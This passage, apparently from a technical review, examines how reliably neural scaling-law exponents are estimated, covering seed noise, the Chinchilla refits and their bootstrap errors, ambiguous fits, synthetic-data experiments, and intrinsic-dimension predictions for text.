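Forecasts beyond the range of the runs are even less certain. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that an uncertain exponent makes the forecast error grow with distance from the runs on a log scale, and that estimating the irreducible loss E adds to the uncertainty. In the six-run example with E known, the standard error of the predicted excess loss is about 2% at the largest run and 5.5% at 10 trillion tokens, which is a hundred times as much data.

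### Random seeds and badly tuned runs

The size of σ depends partly on random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In machine translation, *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) found that randomness in training changed the test loss by up to 2%. The paper then simulated many experiments, drawing each loss from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2% and fitting an exponent each time. The fitted exponents had a standard deviation of 0.02. The exponents from two such experiments would typically differ by about 0.03 even if the true exponents were equal, so a smaller difference between architectures or datasets is weak evidence that the true exponents differ.

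*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained Pythia language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine additional seeds per size. Training was highly consistent across most of the 45 new runs, but some were outliers. A single outlier at the end of a short series of runs can distort the fitted exponent more than ordinary seed noise does.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models. They found enough variation between seeds that training several small models was sometimes more useful than training one large model. A large run extends the range, which makes the slope more precise, but the random error in that one run then strongly affects the slope.

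They also found that including losses from the middle of training runs substantially improved predictions, whereas the Chinchilla team warned that such losses are too high when the learning rate has not yet fallen. Both can be right, because a fit with a biased exponent can still predict the loss of a similar model well. For the same reason, an exponent can be unstable even when prediction error varies little. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) repeated its fits over three seeds and three model sizes and found little variation in prediction error on most benchmarks, but that test did not measure how much the fitted exponents varied.

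Averaging over runs does not remove the error from poor tuning, because a bad learning rate can only raise the loss above what a model's size and data allow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how many training configurations are needed for a scaling law to appear in models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. With four randomly chosen configurations per scale they saw no law, with 64 they saw one that extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 for an accurate fit.

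Small models were harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Models also became less sensitive to configuration as the amount of data grew. A team that tries the same few configurations at every scale will therefore tend to overestimate loss most for its smallest runs, which makes the fitted curve too steep.

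Even with extensive tuning, Lourie and colleagues could not estimate the irreducible loss, E, precisely. They fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The laws agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely, and E determines the forecast at very large scale.

In a comparison of two transformer designs that place their normalization layers differently, one scaled better over the sizes tested. The other appeared to overtake it eventually when each design was fitted with its own E, but not when the two shared one.

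### The Chinchilla data refitted

The disputed Chinchilla exponent illustrates several of these problems. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt from the research organization Epoch AI, reconstructed 245 of the more than 400 runs from a figure in the original paper. The position of each point gave the model size and the compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. The replication left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% above those of other runs with similar compute. It then fitted the usual formula to the remaining 240 runs, and separately to all 245. Standard errors are in parentheses:

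| Constant | Published | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| Data constant B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| Data exponent α | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| Model-size exponent a | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |

Restoring five runs, 2% of the total, raises the data-scaling exponent α by 0.086, slightly more than the difference between the published value and the refit. The model-size exponent hardly changes.

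The refit's higher E accounts for most of its higher α. If we subtract the refit's E, 1.817, from the losses that the published constants predict for a very large model, the apparent exponent between 1 billion and 100 billion tokens is 0.37. The losses predicted by the two sets of constants differ by about 2.4% at 1 billion tokens, almost nothing at 10 billion, and about 1% at 100 billion. An α of 0.285 and one of 0.366 can therefore both look reasonable on a plot of the data, although the replication's statistical tests clearly favored the higher value.

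The standard error of B is also large because its fitted value depends on α. Raising α by 0.02 requires multiplying B by (3 × 10^10)^0.02, or 1.62, to keep the data term unchanged at 30 billion tokens. That 62% change matches the reported uncertainty in B. Readers who use the published B therefore need the exponent to several decimal places. Rounding 0.2849 to 0.28 without adjusting B raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, and this rounding caused most of the poor fit that the replication first noticed.

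The unrounded constants still fitted worse than the new ones. The Chinchilla team confirmed that this was because their code averaged the penalties over runs instead of adding them up. The same constants minimize both the average and the sum, but the average is hundreds of times smaller, so the remaining improvements fell below the search algorithm's stopping threshold and it stopped early.

The same error made the published confidence intervals too narrow. The original paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for α/(a + α), the power with which the best model size grows with compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* found a standard error of 0.018, which corresponds to an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would take about 600,000 runs.

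Both teams used the bootstrap. They repeatedly drew a new sample from the runs, with some runs repeated and others left out, and refitted the formula to each sample. The spread of the refitted values estimates the uncertainty. If the search for the best fit stops almost as soon as it starts, these values stay close to their starting point, and the confidence interval is narrow regardless of the data.

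Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, checked the correction using another figure from the original paper. They read the losses of 115 runs from coordinates stored in the file rather than from colors. Their interval was about 0.045 wide, so errors in reading colors cannot explain the replication's wide interval. They could also recreate a narrow interval with a warm start, which begins every bootstrap refit at the solution for the full dataset. This fits the Chinchilla team's explanation, since a warm start hides uncertainty when the search stops too close to where it began.

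Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, found that the starting point can have this effect. On the 245 reconstructed losses, a search that began at the published constants ended close to them, although a search from the full grid of 4,500 starting points found a better fit.

Warm starts remain in use. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a study of models that send each token through only some of their subnetworks, computed an interval from 500 warm-started refits. It also ran 400 searches from fresh starting points and found a long ridge of constants that fit about equally well, so it treats only two of its exponents as determined by the data.

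### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much such a ridge can matter. They used four published sets of training runs: 123 from Chinchilla, 133 from Meta's Llama 3, 81 from an open suite called Delphi, and 149 on a web corpus called DCLM. For each set, they proceeded as follows:

1. They fitted the five-constant Chinchilla formula from 3,125 starting points and recorded the fitting loss, which is the average penalty for the errors in predicted log loss.
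2. They searched for other constants with an equal or lower fitting loss.
3. Among these, they looked for the fits with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest compute in the data, with 20 tokens per parameter.
4. They compared how much compute the two extreme curves require to reach the same target loss.

All of these fits are at least as good as the standard fit by the usual criterion. Yet the compute requirements differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. The search for extreme fits was not exhaustive, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

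The predicted losses differ much less than the compute requirements. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, excess loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.18, so using 14 times as much compute reduces it by about 37%. For a model the size of Chinchilla, this reduction is about 0.06 nats, or 3% of the total loss. A fit can therefore predict a larger model's loss quite well and still be wrong by an order of magnitude about the resources needed to reach a given loss.

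Part of this ambiguity comes from incomplete optimization. A search from many starting points does not guarantee the best fit, and adding more points does not always help. On the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that provides that guarantee. They rewrote the formula so that increasing any constant can only increase the predicted losses for the training runs. Within any box of possible constants, the predictions then lie between those at two opposite corners. If the smallest error those limits allow is larger than that of a fit already found, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test on each part.

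This method showed that the standard fits had fitting losses 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better optimization would rule out some of the alternatives, especially in the set with the 180% gap, but would not necessarily remove the ambiguity. In a synthetic example, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten losses over a 10,000-fold range of compute, added 2% noise, and fitted a formula with only three constants. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data, two fits with fitting losses within 1% of the minimum differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed for a given loss.

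This example is deliberately ambiguous. The true curve has an exponent of 0.47 at low compute and 0.33 at high compute, and the searches that produced the two fits began near the constants of these two segments. The example proves that near-perfect optimization can leave a large ambiguity, but not that this is common. For the real runs, guaranteed ranges at such a strict tolerance required too much computation because the formula has five constants.

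However, a tolerance of 1% is far stricter than ordinary statistical uncertainty. With ten points, three fitted constants and normal noise, a conventional 95% confidence region includes fits whose squared error is up to about 2.9 times the minimum. The standard analysis also uses one seed per run, so retraining the models could change both the fitted constants and the range of near-equal alternatives.

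These comparisons concern compute, and Mlodozeniec and Frei do not translate them into a range for α. Given the formula, α probably trades off somewhat against the other constants, but the 14-fold and 146-fold ranges do not measure uncertainty about the amount of data alone.

### How often fitting choices matter

Few papers report enough for readers to check for these problems. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 quantified a scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve. Nineteen provided analysis code, and 17 provided the measured results or model checkpoints. The papers that stated their number of data points used between four and several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. By the slope formula, a few points can be enough if they span a wide range and E is known, but many of these studies also estimate E and several other constants.

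Some papers take logarithms and fit a straight line to avoid a difficult search. Li and colleagues caution that this changes the distribution of the errors and exaggerates those at small values. The largest runs have the smallest excess losses, which are also the most sensitive to E.

To see which choices matter, they refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data, a second published dataset and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They compared the results mainly by the model size and amount of data that each fit recommends for a given compute budget:

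- Using one learning rate for all sizes, instead of the best one for each run, changed the fit dramatically in some cases.
- Removing the largest models caused a major shift in the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters.
- Restricting the runs to at most 18 tokens per parameter produced recommendations below 18 at large scale, and restricting them to at least 22 produced recommendations above 22.
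- Changing the penalty for errors had a smaller effect, but still gave a wide range of recommendations.
- Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula consistently recommended training on a single token, a nonsensical result that may partly reflect how little the original paper says about its fitting procedure.

The effect of limiting the token-to-parameter ratio is the most troubling for forecasts. Both restricted datasets excluded runs at the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and each fit's recommendation moved toward the kind of runs it was fitted to. A researcher who designs an experiment around an assumed optimum can therefore get results that seem to confirm it.

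Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, were more reassuring about that rule. They found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ by as much as 15.2% from a standard calculation based on the models' dimensions. When they refitted the law with three different versions of the counts, all five constants stayed within their error bars, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed close to 20.

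They then introduced deliberate errors into the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the constant A but barely affected the exponents. Adding a fixed number to every count, as might happen if a study wrongly included or excluded the embedding table, moved the model-size exponent from 0.199 to 0.481. The data exponent stayed within its error bars throughout. Exaggerating or compressing the differences between large and small models also changed the model-size exponent but not the data exponent.

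As expected, α was stable in these tests, because they changed N but not the token counts or losses. The additive errors moved the fitted E from 1.565 to 1.897 without a matching change in α. At a fixed model size, an error in E distorts α only if it changes the sum E + A·N^(-a), and the size term can offset a change in E. An error in E is therefore less likely to distort α in the joint fit than in a single curve fitted with an assumed E, provided that each model size has runs with a wide range of D.

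The best ratio of D to N can also be more robust than the exponents used to calculate it. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when a·A·N^(-a) equals α·B·D^(-α), which means that the same small percentage increase in either N or D would reduce the loss by the same amount. This condition does not depend on E, and within the range of the runs the data constrain its two terms better than they constrain each constant.

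According to *Chinchilla Scaling*, the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model with Chinchilla's compute budget. The refitted constants imply about 20, which is the ratio the original team used. At 10^26 operations, more than 100 times Chinchilla's budget, the refit is compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

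## Controlled experiments on synthetic data

Nobody knows the true dimension, smoothness or feature frequencies of natural text, so when a predicted exponent disagrees with a fitted one, either the theory or its inputs may be wrong. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by generating the training data themselves.

### Student networks and data of known dimension

Sharma and Kaplan tested their 4/d estimate of the model-size exponent a on functions whose number of inputs they controlled. They gave a teacher network with random weights 20 inputs and set all but k of them to zero, with k from 2 to 19. Student networks of many sizes then learned to imitate the teacher on unlimited new random inputs, so the remaining error depended mainly on the student's size.

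They measured the intrinsic dimension d separately, using 12,000 points from each student's last hidden layer. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, this ratio exceeds μ with probability μ^(-d), so its distribution gives d.

The measured d was close to 4/a for both squared error and cross-entropy. The number of inputs k predicted 4/a somewhat less well, because d was usually a little below k. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the method underestimates the dimension, or that some random teachers hardly use some of their inputs. Screening the teachers first improved the agreement between d and k.

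They also checked the reasoning behind the formula. A teacher with three inputs gave 4/a = 3.3, and one with six inputs gave 4.9. When they added the two outputs to make a nine-input function, the measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two parts' dimensions, but 4/a stayed near the dimension of the larger part. The students had apparently learned the two parts separately, as the theory allows. Replacing squared error with the p-th power of the error changed the exponent to about 2p/d, as predicted.

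These results support the geometric argument where its assumptions hold, but they do not test the data exponent α, because every student model had ample training data.

### Transformers that learn operators

In *Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network*, Yan, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data. An operator turns one function into another, for example the initial shape of a wave into its shape a second later. They proved that a suitable transformer trained on n input functions has a squared error of at most order n^(-2/(2 + q)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here q is the sum of the number of parameters that describe the input functions, the dimension of the space on which the output is defined, and a term that accounts for observing each input at only finitely many points. Each part of the sum is larger when the functions or the operator are less smooth.

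They then trained transformers on 32 to 1,024 solutions of two equations, Burgers' equation for viscous flow and the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation for waves. The last column below is the largest exponent the bound can give for these problems, calculated for extremely smooth inputs and an operator with a bounded slope:

| Equation | Parameters describing the inputs | Measured data exponent | Largest exponent in the bound |
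|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' | 2 | 2.83 | 0.40 |
| Burgers' | 8 | 2.51 | 0.18 |
| KdV | 4 | 2.10 | 0.29 |
| KdV | 8 | 1.47 | 0.18 |

For each equation, learning was slower with more input parameters, as the theorem suggests. However, the measured exponents are 7 to 14 times larger than the bound's. Going from two to eight parameters in Burgers' equation reduced the measured exponent by 11%, whereas the bound's exponent falls by more than half. Yan and colleagues do not treat the measured values as estimates of the theoretical rate, which is only an upper bound on the error. The gap probably arises because the theorem allows noisy outputs and barely smooth operators, whereas the solutions of these equations change very smoothly with their parameters. Knowing the exact dimension is not enough to predict the exponent without also knowing the smoothness.

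### Random walks without power laws

Barkeshli and colleagues used data closer to language, in the form of sequences of discrete tokens that a transformer predicts one at a time. Each token is a node in a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 50,000 links. A training sequence is a walk that moves at every step to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current node. Every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, so neither the token frequencies nor the transition probabilities follow a power law. The tokens also have no obvious geometry that a manifold theory could apply to.

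The task amounts to learning a table of which nodes follow which, and a simple learner could do this by counting transitions. Its error is easy to calculate:

1. Estimating the probabilities of k outcomes from c observations leaves an expected excess cross-entropy of about (k − 1)/(2c).
2. A node that makes up a fraction p of the tokens provides about pD observations, so its excess loss is (k − 1)/(2pD), where k is now its number of neighbours.
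3. In the average over all tokens, this node has weight p, which cancels the p in the denominator.
4. Adding up the nodes gives a total excess loss of (2 × links − nodes)/(2D), or about 49,000/D nats for this graph.

Counting therefore gives a data exponent of 1 once D is large. Two-layer transformers trained for one pass had an average exponent of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.014 across model sizes. They needed 2.5 times as much data to halve the excess loss, compared with twice as much for counting. A power law fit the curves far better than the best exponential did, with about one twenty-fourth of the squared error.

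In Hutter's memorization model, the error falls as a power slower than 1/n only if the data has a heavy tail of rare features. This graph has no such tail, so the slowdown must come from the transformer or its training. The exponent was similar, at 0.74, on a graph of the same size in which the number of links per node follows a power law.

The exponent for random walks is not always 0.75, however. It was 0.68 on a graph with 1,000 nodes and 1.36 on one with 50,000 nodes and 2 million links. An exponent above 1 is possible because counting does not use the fact that all neighbours of a node are equally likely. A learner that uses this fact only has to discover which links exist. The exponent was 0.85 on the same large graph when the transition probabilities were unequal. Both large-graph values are less reliable than the others, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.15. Barkeshli and colleagues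 also report that the random-graph results depended on a careful search for good training settings.

### From word pairs to natural language

The same team then made the data gradually more like language. In the simplest dataset, each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from 33 million token pairs in the FineWeb-edu web pages. The next two datasets contain text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers trained on FineWeb-edu, and the last is FineWeb-edu itself. Text from a four-layer generator gave almost the same results as text from the two-layer one, perhaps because the two-layer transformers trained on the generated text could not distinguish the two kinds.

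| Training data | Estimated entropy (nats per token) | Model-size exponent a | Data exponent α | a/(1 + a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Natural language, same training settings | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Natural language, standard parameterization | 3.18 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

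Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that as the data become more complex, the model-size exponent falls steadily from 0.98 to 0.35 while the data exponent stays near 0.5. But the runs that gave 0.35 differed from the others in parameterization, context length and batch size as well as data. With those settings held constant, the model-size exponent stops falling at 0.50, and the data exponent falls from 0.55 to 0.41. The decline in the data exponent is modest compared with its variation between model sizes (standard deviation 0.05 to 0.09).

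In either version the data exponent changes much less than the model-size exponent. This is hard to reconcile with theories that derive both from one property of the data. Bahri and colleagues' theory for exact labels predicts that the two exponents are equal, but they are far apart for word pairs. The manifold and quantization theories predict a data exponent of a/(1 + a), but the measured value is higher in every row. The second comparison is not decisive, because a/(1 + a) applies to models of unlimited size, while these data exponents come from fits at fixed model size, where a larger value is expected.

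### One grammar, two architectures

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compares architectures on the same data, whereas most of the experiments described so far varied the data. The data come from an artificial grammar with several levels, in which each symbol expands into a short string by one of several equally likely rules. The model is trained only on the lowest level, where it predicts the last token from the others. No two symbols expand into the same string, so the rules and the full lowest-level string together determine all the hidden symbols.

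The correlations that reveal the rules are weaker between tokens that are farther apart in the tree of expansions. Each extra link on the path between two tokens divides the expected squared correlation by the number of rules per symbol. With eight rules per symbol, two extra links make the squared correlation 64 times smaller. The square of the sampling noise falls as 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so detecting the weaker correlation takes about 64 times as many examples.

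Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position, much as the grammar applies the same rules throughout the sequence. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, this lets them use stronger correlations than transformers can, because a transformer's attention covers the whole sequence with no built-in preference for neighbouring tokens. They predicted that convolutional networks would improve faster with more data, and their experiments confirmed it. The grammar's regular tree suits convolution unusually well, so the ranking may not carry over to text. But two architectures can have different learning curves on the same data, so a theory cannot predict the exponent from the data alone.

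### A theory in which the data do not set the exponents

Liu and Gore's position that the data do not affect the exponents goes much further. In their full formula, the data change only the coefficients:

L = c₁·τ^(-1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + E

where m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers and τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If every batch contains new text and the batch size and learning rate stay the same, τ is proportional to D, and the data exponent is 1/3.

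The first term is the one-third law for softmax, in which the typical score size β grows slowly during training. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* tested this law with a one-layer student that learned to match a teacher's probabilities for 128 classes. The inputs and the teacher's weights were random, with no power law built in. The loss fell roughly exponentially when the teacher's scores were small, which made its probabilities fairly even, and followed a power law with an exponent close to 1/3 when the scores were large.

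The law holds only in an intermediate range. For normally distributed scores, β must exceed about √(2·ln W), where W is the number of classes. This threshold is 3.1 for 128 classes and 4.7 for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. β must also be far below the size of the teacher's scores, because a student close to its teacher converges exponentially. In a numerical check within this range, the loss fell as β^(-1.15) and the gradient as β^(-2.26), while theory predicts powers of −1 and −2. Together the measured powers imply a time exponent of 0.35. In some runs with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, the loss followed the one-third law even though β hardly grew. The paper attributes this to changes in the direction of the weights, so the exponent can also arise without much growth in the scores.

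The width term comes from superposition, the representation of more features than a model has dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a small network to compress up to 10,240 features into m numbers and then reconstruct them. They used weight decay to control how many features the network represented:

- With strong weight decay, the network kept roughly the most frequent features and ignored the rest. The loss was then the total frequency of the ignored features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(-(1 + z)), the loss falls at best as m^(-z), so the exponent depends on the data.
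- When the training rule instead pushed every feature's vector toward length 1, the network represented all the features with overlapping vectors. An active feature then produced small false signals for the others. When far more than m vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest squared overlap cannot be below about 1/m. The most frequent features came close to this limit, and the loss fell as 1/m.

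The inverse-width law held for feature frequencies that fell exponentially, linearly or as a power of rank, but failed when they fell too steeply. The measured width exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2z, so it depends on the data again once z exceeds 1/2. Liu and colleagues observed this rule but did not derive it.

They also examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the vectors that represent output tokens fell roughly as 1/m, and the loss fell with a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. However, the wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the fit does not isolate the effect of width.

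For the depth term, Liu and Gore rely on evidence that most layers of a language model make similar small corrections. If the layers' errors are independent, averaging over ℓ layers reduces the squared error as 1/ℓ. If the layers followed a smooth process step by step, the depth exponent would be 3 instead of 1. Since N is about 12·m²·ℓ, a model with the best ratio of width to depth has both m and ℓ proportional to N^(1/3), which makes the model-size exponent 1/3 as well.

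### Fits with fixed and free exponents

Liu and Gore's main fits hold the exponents at these values and estimate only the coefficients and the irreducible loss. The resulting curves match the losses of the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer models well. But a good match with fixed exponents does not exclude other values, because E can compensate. The appendix has more informative fits, in which the exponents were free:

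| Runs | Left out of the fit | Time or data exponent | Other exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four of eight models | First one or two checkpoints | 0.31 to 0.37 (time) | None fitted |
| Chinchilla, 245 runs | 10 runs with the least data | 0.34 ± 0.01 | Width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer, 404 runs | 80 runs with the highest loss | 0.349 ± 0.009 | Model size 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The time and data exponents are close to 1/3 in all three families, which is the best evidence for the theory. The other exponents are less convincing. The width exponent for Chinchilla is two standard errors below 1, and the model-size exponent for Farseer is three standard errors below 1/3. The Pythia fit for width and depth estimates three constants from only six models, and Liu and Gore acknowledge that it is less conclusive than the time fit. In Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so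 the effects of width and depth cannot be separated in those runs.

For Chinchilla and Farseer, Liu and Gore also chose how many runs to leave out by minimizing the standard errors of the coefficients in the fixed-exponent formula. This favors runs that the formula fits well, and the quoted uncertainties don't include the effect of that choice. They justify leaving runs out by arguing that undertrained models have not yet reached the regime the theory describes. But Videau and colleagues' additive fit to Farseer gave a data exponent of 0.24. The difference from 0.349 may come partly from the fitting method and partly from leaving out a fifth of the grid.

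### One third against 0.5 and 0.75

In Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments, the number of training steps is proportional to D, so their synthetic data also provide a test of the one-third law. The data exponents were higher than one-third, at about 0.75 for most of the smaller random graphs and about 0.5 for the language series.

The theory may not apply to the random walks. The one-third law depends on near-ties between the leading candidates, which larger scores resolve only slowly. In an unbiased walk, the neighbours of a node are exactly tied and every other node has a probability of zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of neighbours and other nodes differ by an amount proportional to β. The excess loss and the gradient then fall exponentially in β, so β grows as the logarithm of training time and the loss falls as 1/τ. By this reasoning, the softmax would give an exponent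 of 1 here instead of 1/3. The measured exponent of 0.75 lies between the two.

The theory may also not apply to the word-pair data, because it requires peaked distributions. The data's entropy of 5.40 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 220 equally likely tokens, compared with about 24 for natural language, at 3.18 nats. In the runs with matched settings, the data exponent fell toward 1/3 as the entropy decreased, which favors Liu and Gore's account.

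The runs with standard parameterization do not fit the one-third law, and adding layers moved them further from it. Their exponent on natural language was 0.51 with two layers and 0.55 with four. The gap is unlikely to arise because the best learning rate changes with the length of the run, which would make training time τ not exactly proportional to D. For the one-third law to give an exponent of 0.5 in D, τ would have to grow as D^1.5, so the learning rate would have to rise as the square root of D, which would be unusual. Barkeshli and colleagues do not report measurements of β during training, which would help to show whether these small models had reached the intermediate range.

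A more direct test would vary the number of training steps separately from the amount of data, for example by making several passes over a fixed set of walks. Liu and Gore expect steps to limit language-model training once the data are varied enough. If so, repeating old walks should reduce the loss about as much as adding new ones. Barkeshli and colleagues also suspect that tying steps to data affects their results, and suggest that separating the two could raise the data exponent.

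## A direct test using the intrinsic dimension of text

The manifold theory predicts a data exponent of 2s/(2s + d) for text with intrinsic dimension d and smoothness s. To test this on real text, Havrilla and Liao estimated d from the vectors inside a trained model, assumed s = 1, and compared the resulting exponent, 2/(2 + d), with the slope of a measured learning curve. The prediction has no constant they could adjust to match the curve, so a close match would be stronger evidence for the theory than if they had fitted the exponent to the curve.

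### The measurements

Havrilla and Liao trained GPT-style transformers with 125 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 768 on three datasets: OpenWebText, the SQL part of The Stack (a collection of openly licensed source code), and TinyStories (simple children's stories written by language models). For each dataset, they varied the amount of training data over three orders of magnitude and kept the model size fixed. They plotted test loss against the amount of data on log-log axes, fitted a straight line, and took its slope as the exponent.

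Raw text has no natural measure of distance, so they measured distances between the vectors that a transformer computes for tokens in its final layer:

1. They trained a model on the full training set for 200,000 steps or until it converged.
2. They ran a random stretch of 1,024 tokens from each test document through the model and kept the final-layer vectors of 32 random tokens.
3. They shuffled the vectors from all documents together and split them into batches of 4,096.
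4. In each batch they estimated the dimension from every vector's 20 nearest neighbours, then averaged over the batches.

The last step relies on a simple fact. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a distance r of a point grows as r^d. If r_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the maximum-likelihood estimate at that point is

d = 19 / Σ ln(r₂₀/r_j), summed over j = 1 to 19

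The estimated dimension is high when a point's 20 nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it. In 5 dimensions, the 10th neighbour is typically 87% as far away as the 20th. The figure is 95.5% in 15 dimensions and 96.6% in 20. Because these last two figures are so close, a small distortion of the distances can shift a high estimate by several dimensions.

All three learning curves were nearly straight, with exponents between 0.10 and 0.15. TinyStories had the largest exponent, followed by SQL and then OpenWebText. The predicted exponents were within 0.02 of the fitted ones and mostly higher. OpenWebText had an estimated dimension of 15.56, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.114, so its fitted exponent must be between 0.10 and about 0.13. TinyStories had the lowest estimated dimension, as its larger fitted exponent would suggest, so its predicted exponent must be between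 0.114 and 0.17.

### How much an agreement within 0.02 shows

The three fitted exponents span a range of only 0.05, so a guess of 0.125 for every dataset, made without measuring any dimension, would have been within 0.025 of each. The dataset with the lowest dimension also had the steepest curve, which is more informative, but that match would occur by chance one time in three.

An error of 0.02 also has a large practical effect when exponents are this small. Halving the excess loss takes about 320 times as much data if the exponent is 0.12, and about 1,000 times as much if it is 0.10.

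Most of the measured curves also fell more slowly than predicted. This is awkward because the prediction comes from an upper bound on the error, and one would hope to see the error fall faster than a worst-case guarantee requires. The slower decline does not refute the bound, because over a thousandfold range of data a difference of 0.02 in the exponent changes the loss by only 15%, which the bound's unspecified constant can easily account for.

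### Total loss against excess loss

A more serious problem is that the theorem describes the excess loss, while Havrilla and Liao fitted straight lines to the total loss, with no irreducible term. The slope of the total loss equals α times the fraction of the loss that is excess, so the two exponents can agree only if that fraction is close to 1.

A rough calculation for OpenWebText shows how unlikely this is. If α is 0.114 and the slope of the total loss is at least 0.10, excess loss must make up at least 88% of the total. At an illustrative total loss of 3.5 nats, that leaves at most 0.43 nats of irreducible loss. Because the model size was fixed, the irreducible loss includes both the entropy of the text and the loss due to the limits of a 125-million-parameter model. With the published Chinchilla constants, these are 1.69 and about 0.72 nats, or 2.4 in total. The two studies used different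 text and tokenizers, but that is unlikely to explain a more than fivefold difference.

If the floor were 2.4 nats, excess loss would be about 31% of a 3.5-nat total, and slopes of 0.10 to 0.13 would correspond to data exponents of about 0.32 to 0.43. These exponents are similar to those other teams found when they included an irreducible term, and well above the predicted 0.114.

Solving the formula for the dimension gives d = 2/α − 2, so exponents of 0.28, 0.37 and 0.5 imply about 5, 3.4 and 2 dimensions, whereas Havrilla and Liao measured between 13 and 20. Including the irreducible loss therefore removes the close agreement, but it also removes the conflict with the upper bound, because the excess loss now falls faster than the bound requires. The theorem can thus be correct as an upper bound even if it predicts the learning curve poorly.

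The fixed model size further complicates the comparison. In the theorem, the size of the best model grows as n^(d/(2 + d)), so when d is 15.56, a thousandfold increase in data makes it about 450 times larger. The closest match to this assumption in published fits is the exponent that Videau and colleagues estimated for a model of unlimited size, which was 0.16 on one set of runs and 0.20 on another. These exponents correspond to 10.5 and 8 dimensions. Both dimensions are below the measured range, but much closer to it than those implied by the Chinchilla exponents, and the fits do not determine them precisely.

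### Why estimates of the dimension differ

The estimator assumes that a point's 20 nearest neighbours are close enough for the surface around them to be nearly flat and evenly filled. In 15 dimensions, 4,096 points are too sparse for that. If they filled a ball evenly, a sphere around the centre would need about 70% of the ball's radius to contain 20 of them. The distances then depend on the shape and edges of the whole cloud as well as on its dimension, which usually makes high estimates too low. More data hardly helps, because halving the radius of the neighbourhoods takes about 33,000 times as many points.

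Havrilla and Liao varied several aspects of the measurement and describe the estimates as fairly stable. On OpenWebText, increasing the model's width from 768 to 1,536 raised the estimated dimension from 15.56 to 18.68. On The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, the estimate rose from 15.56 with a model of 410 million parameters to 20.02 with one of 12.8 billion. The estimate also varied with position in the context, from 15.86 for very short sequences to 12.9 at around 1,024 tokens.

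Small changes in the estimated dimension d greatly change the predicted data requirement, because d enters the exponent. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1 + d/2) times as much data, so every two extra dimensions double the requirement. Doubling the width lowers the predicted exponent from 0.114 to 0.097 and triples the data requirement, from about 440 times to 1,300 times. The text is the same in both cases, so at least part of the estimated dimension is a property of the model.

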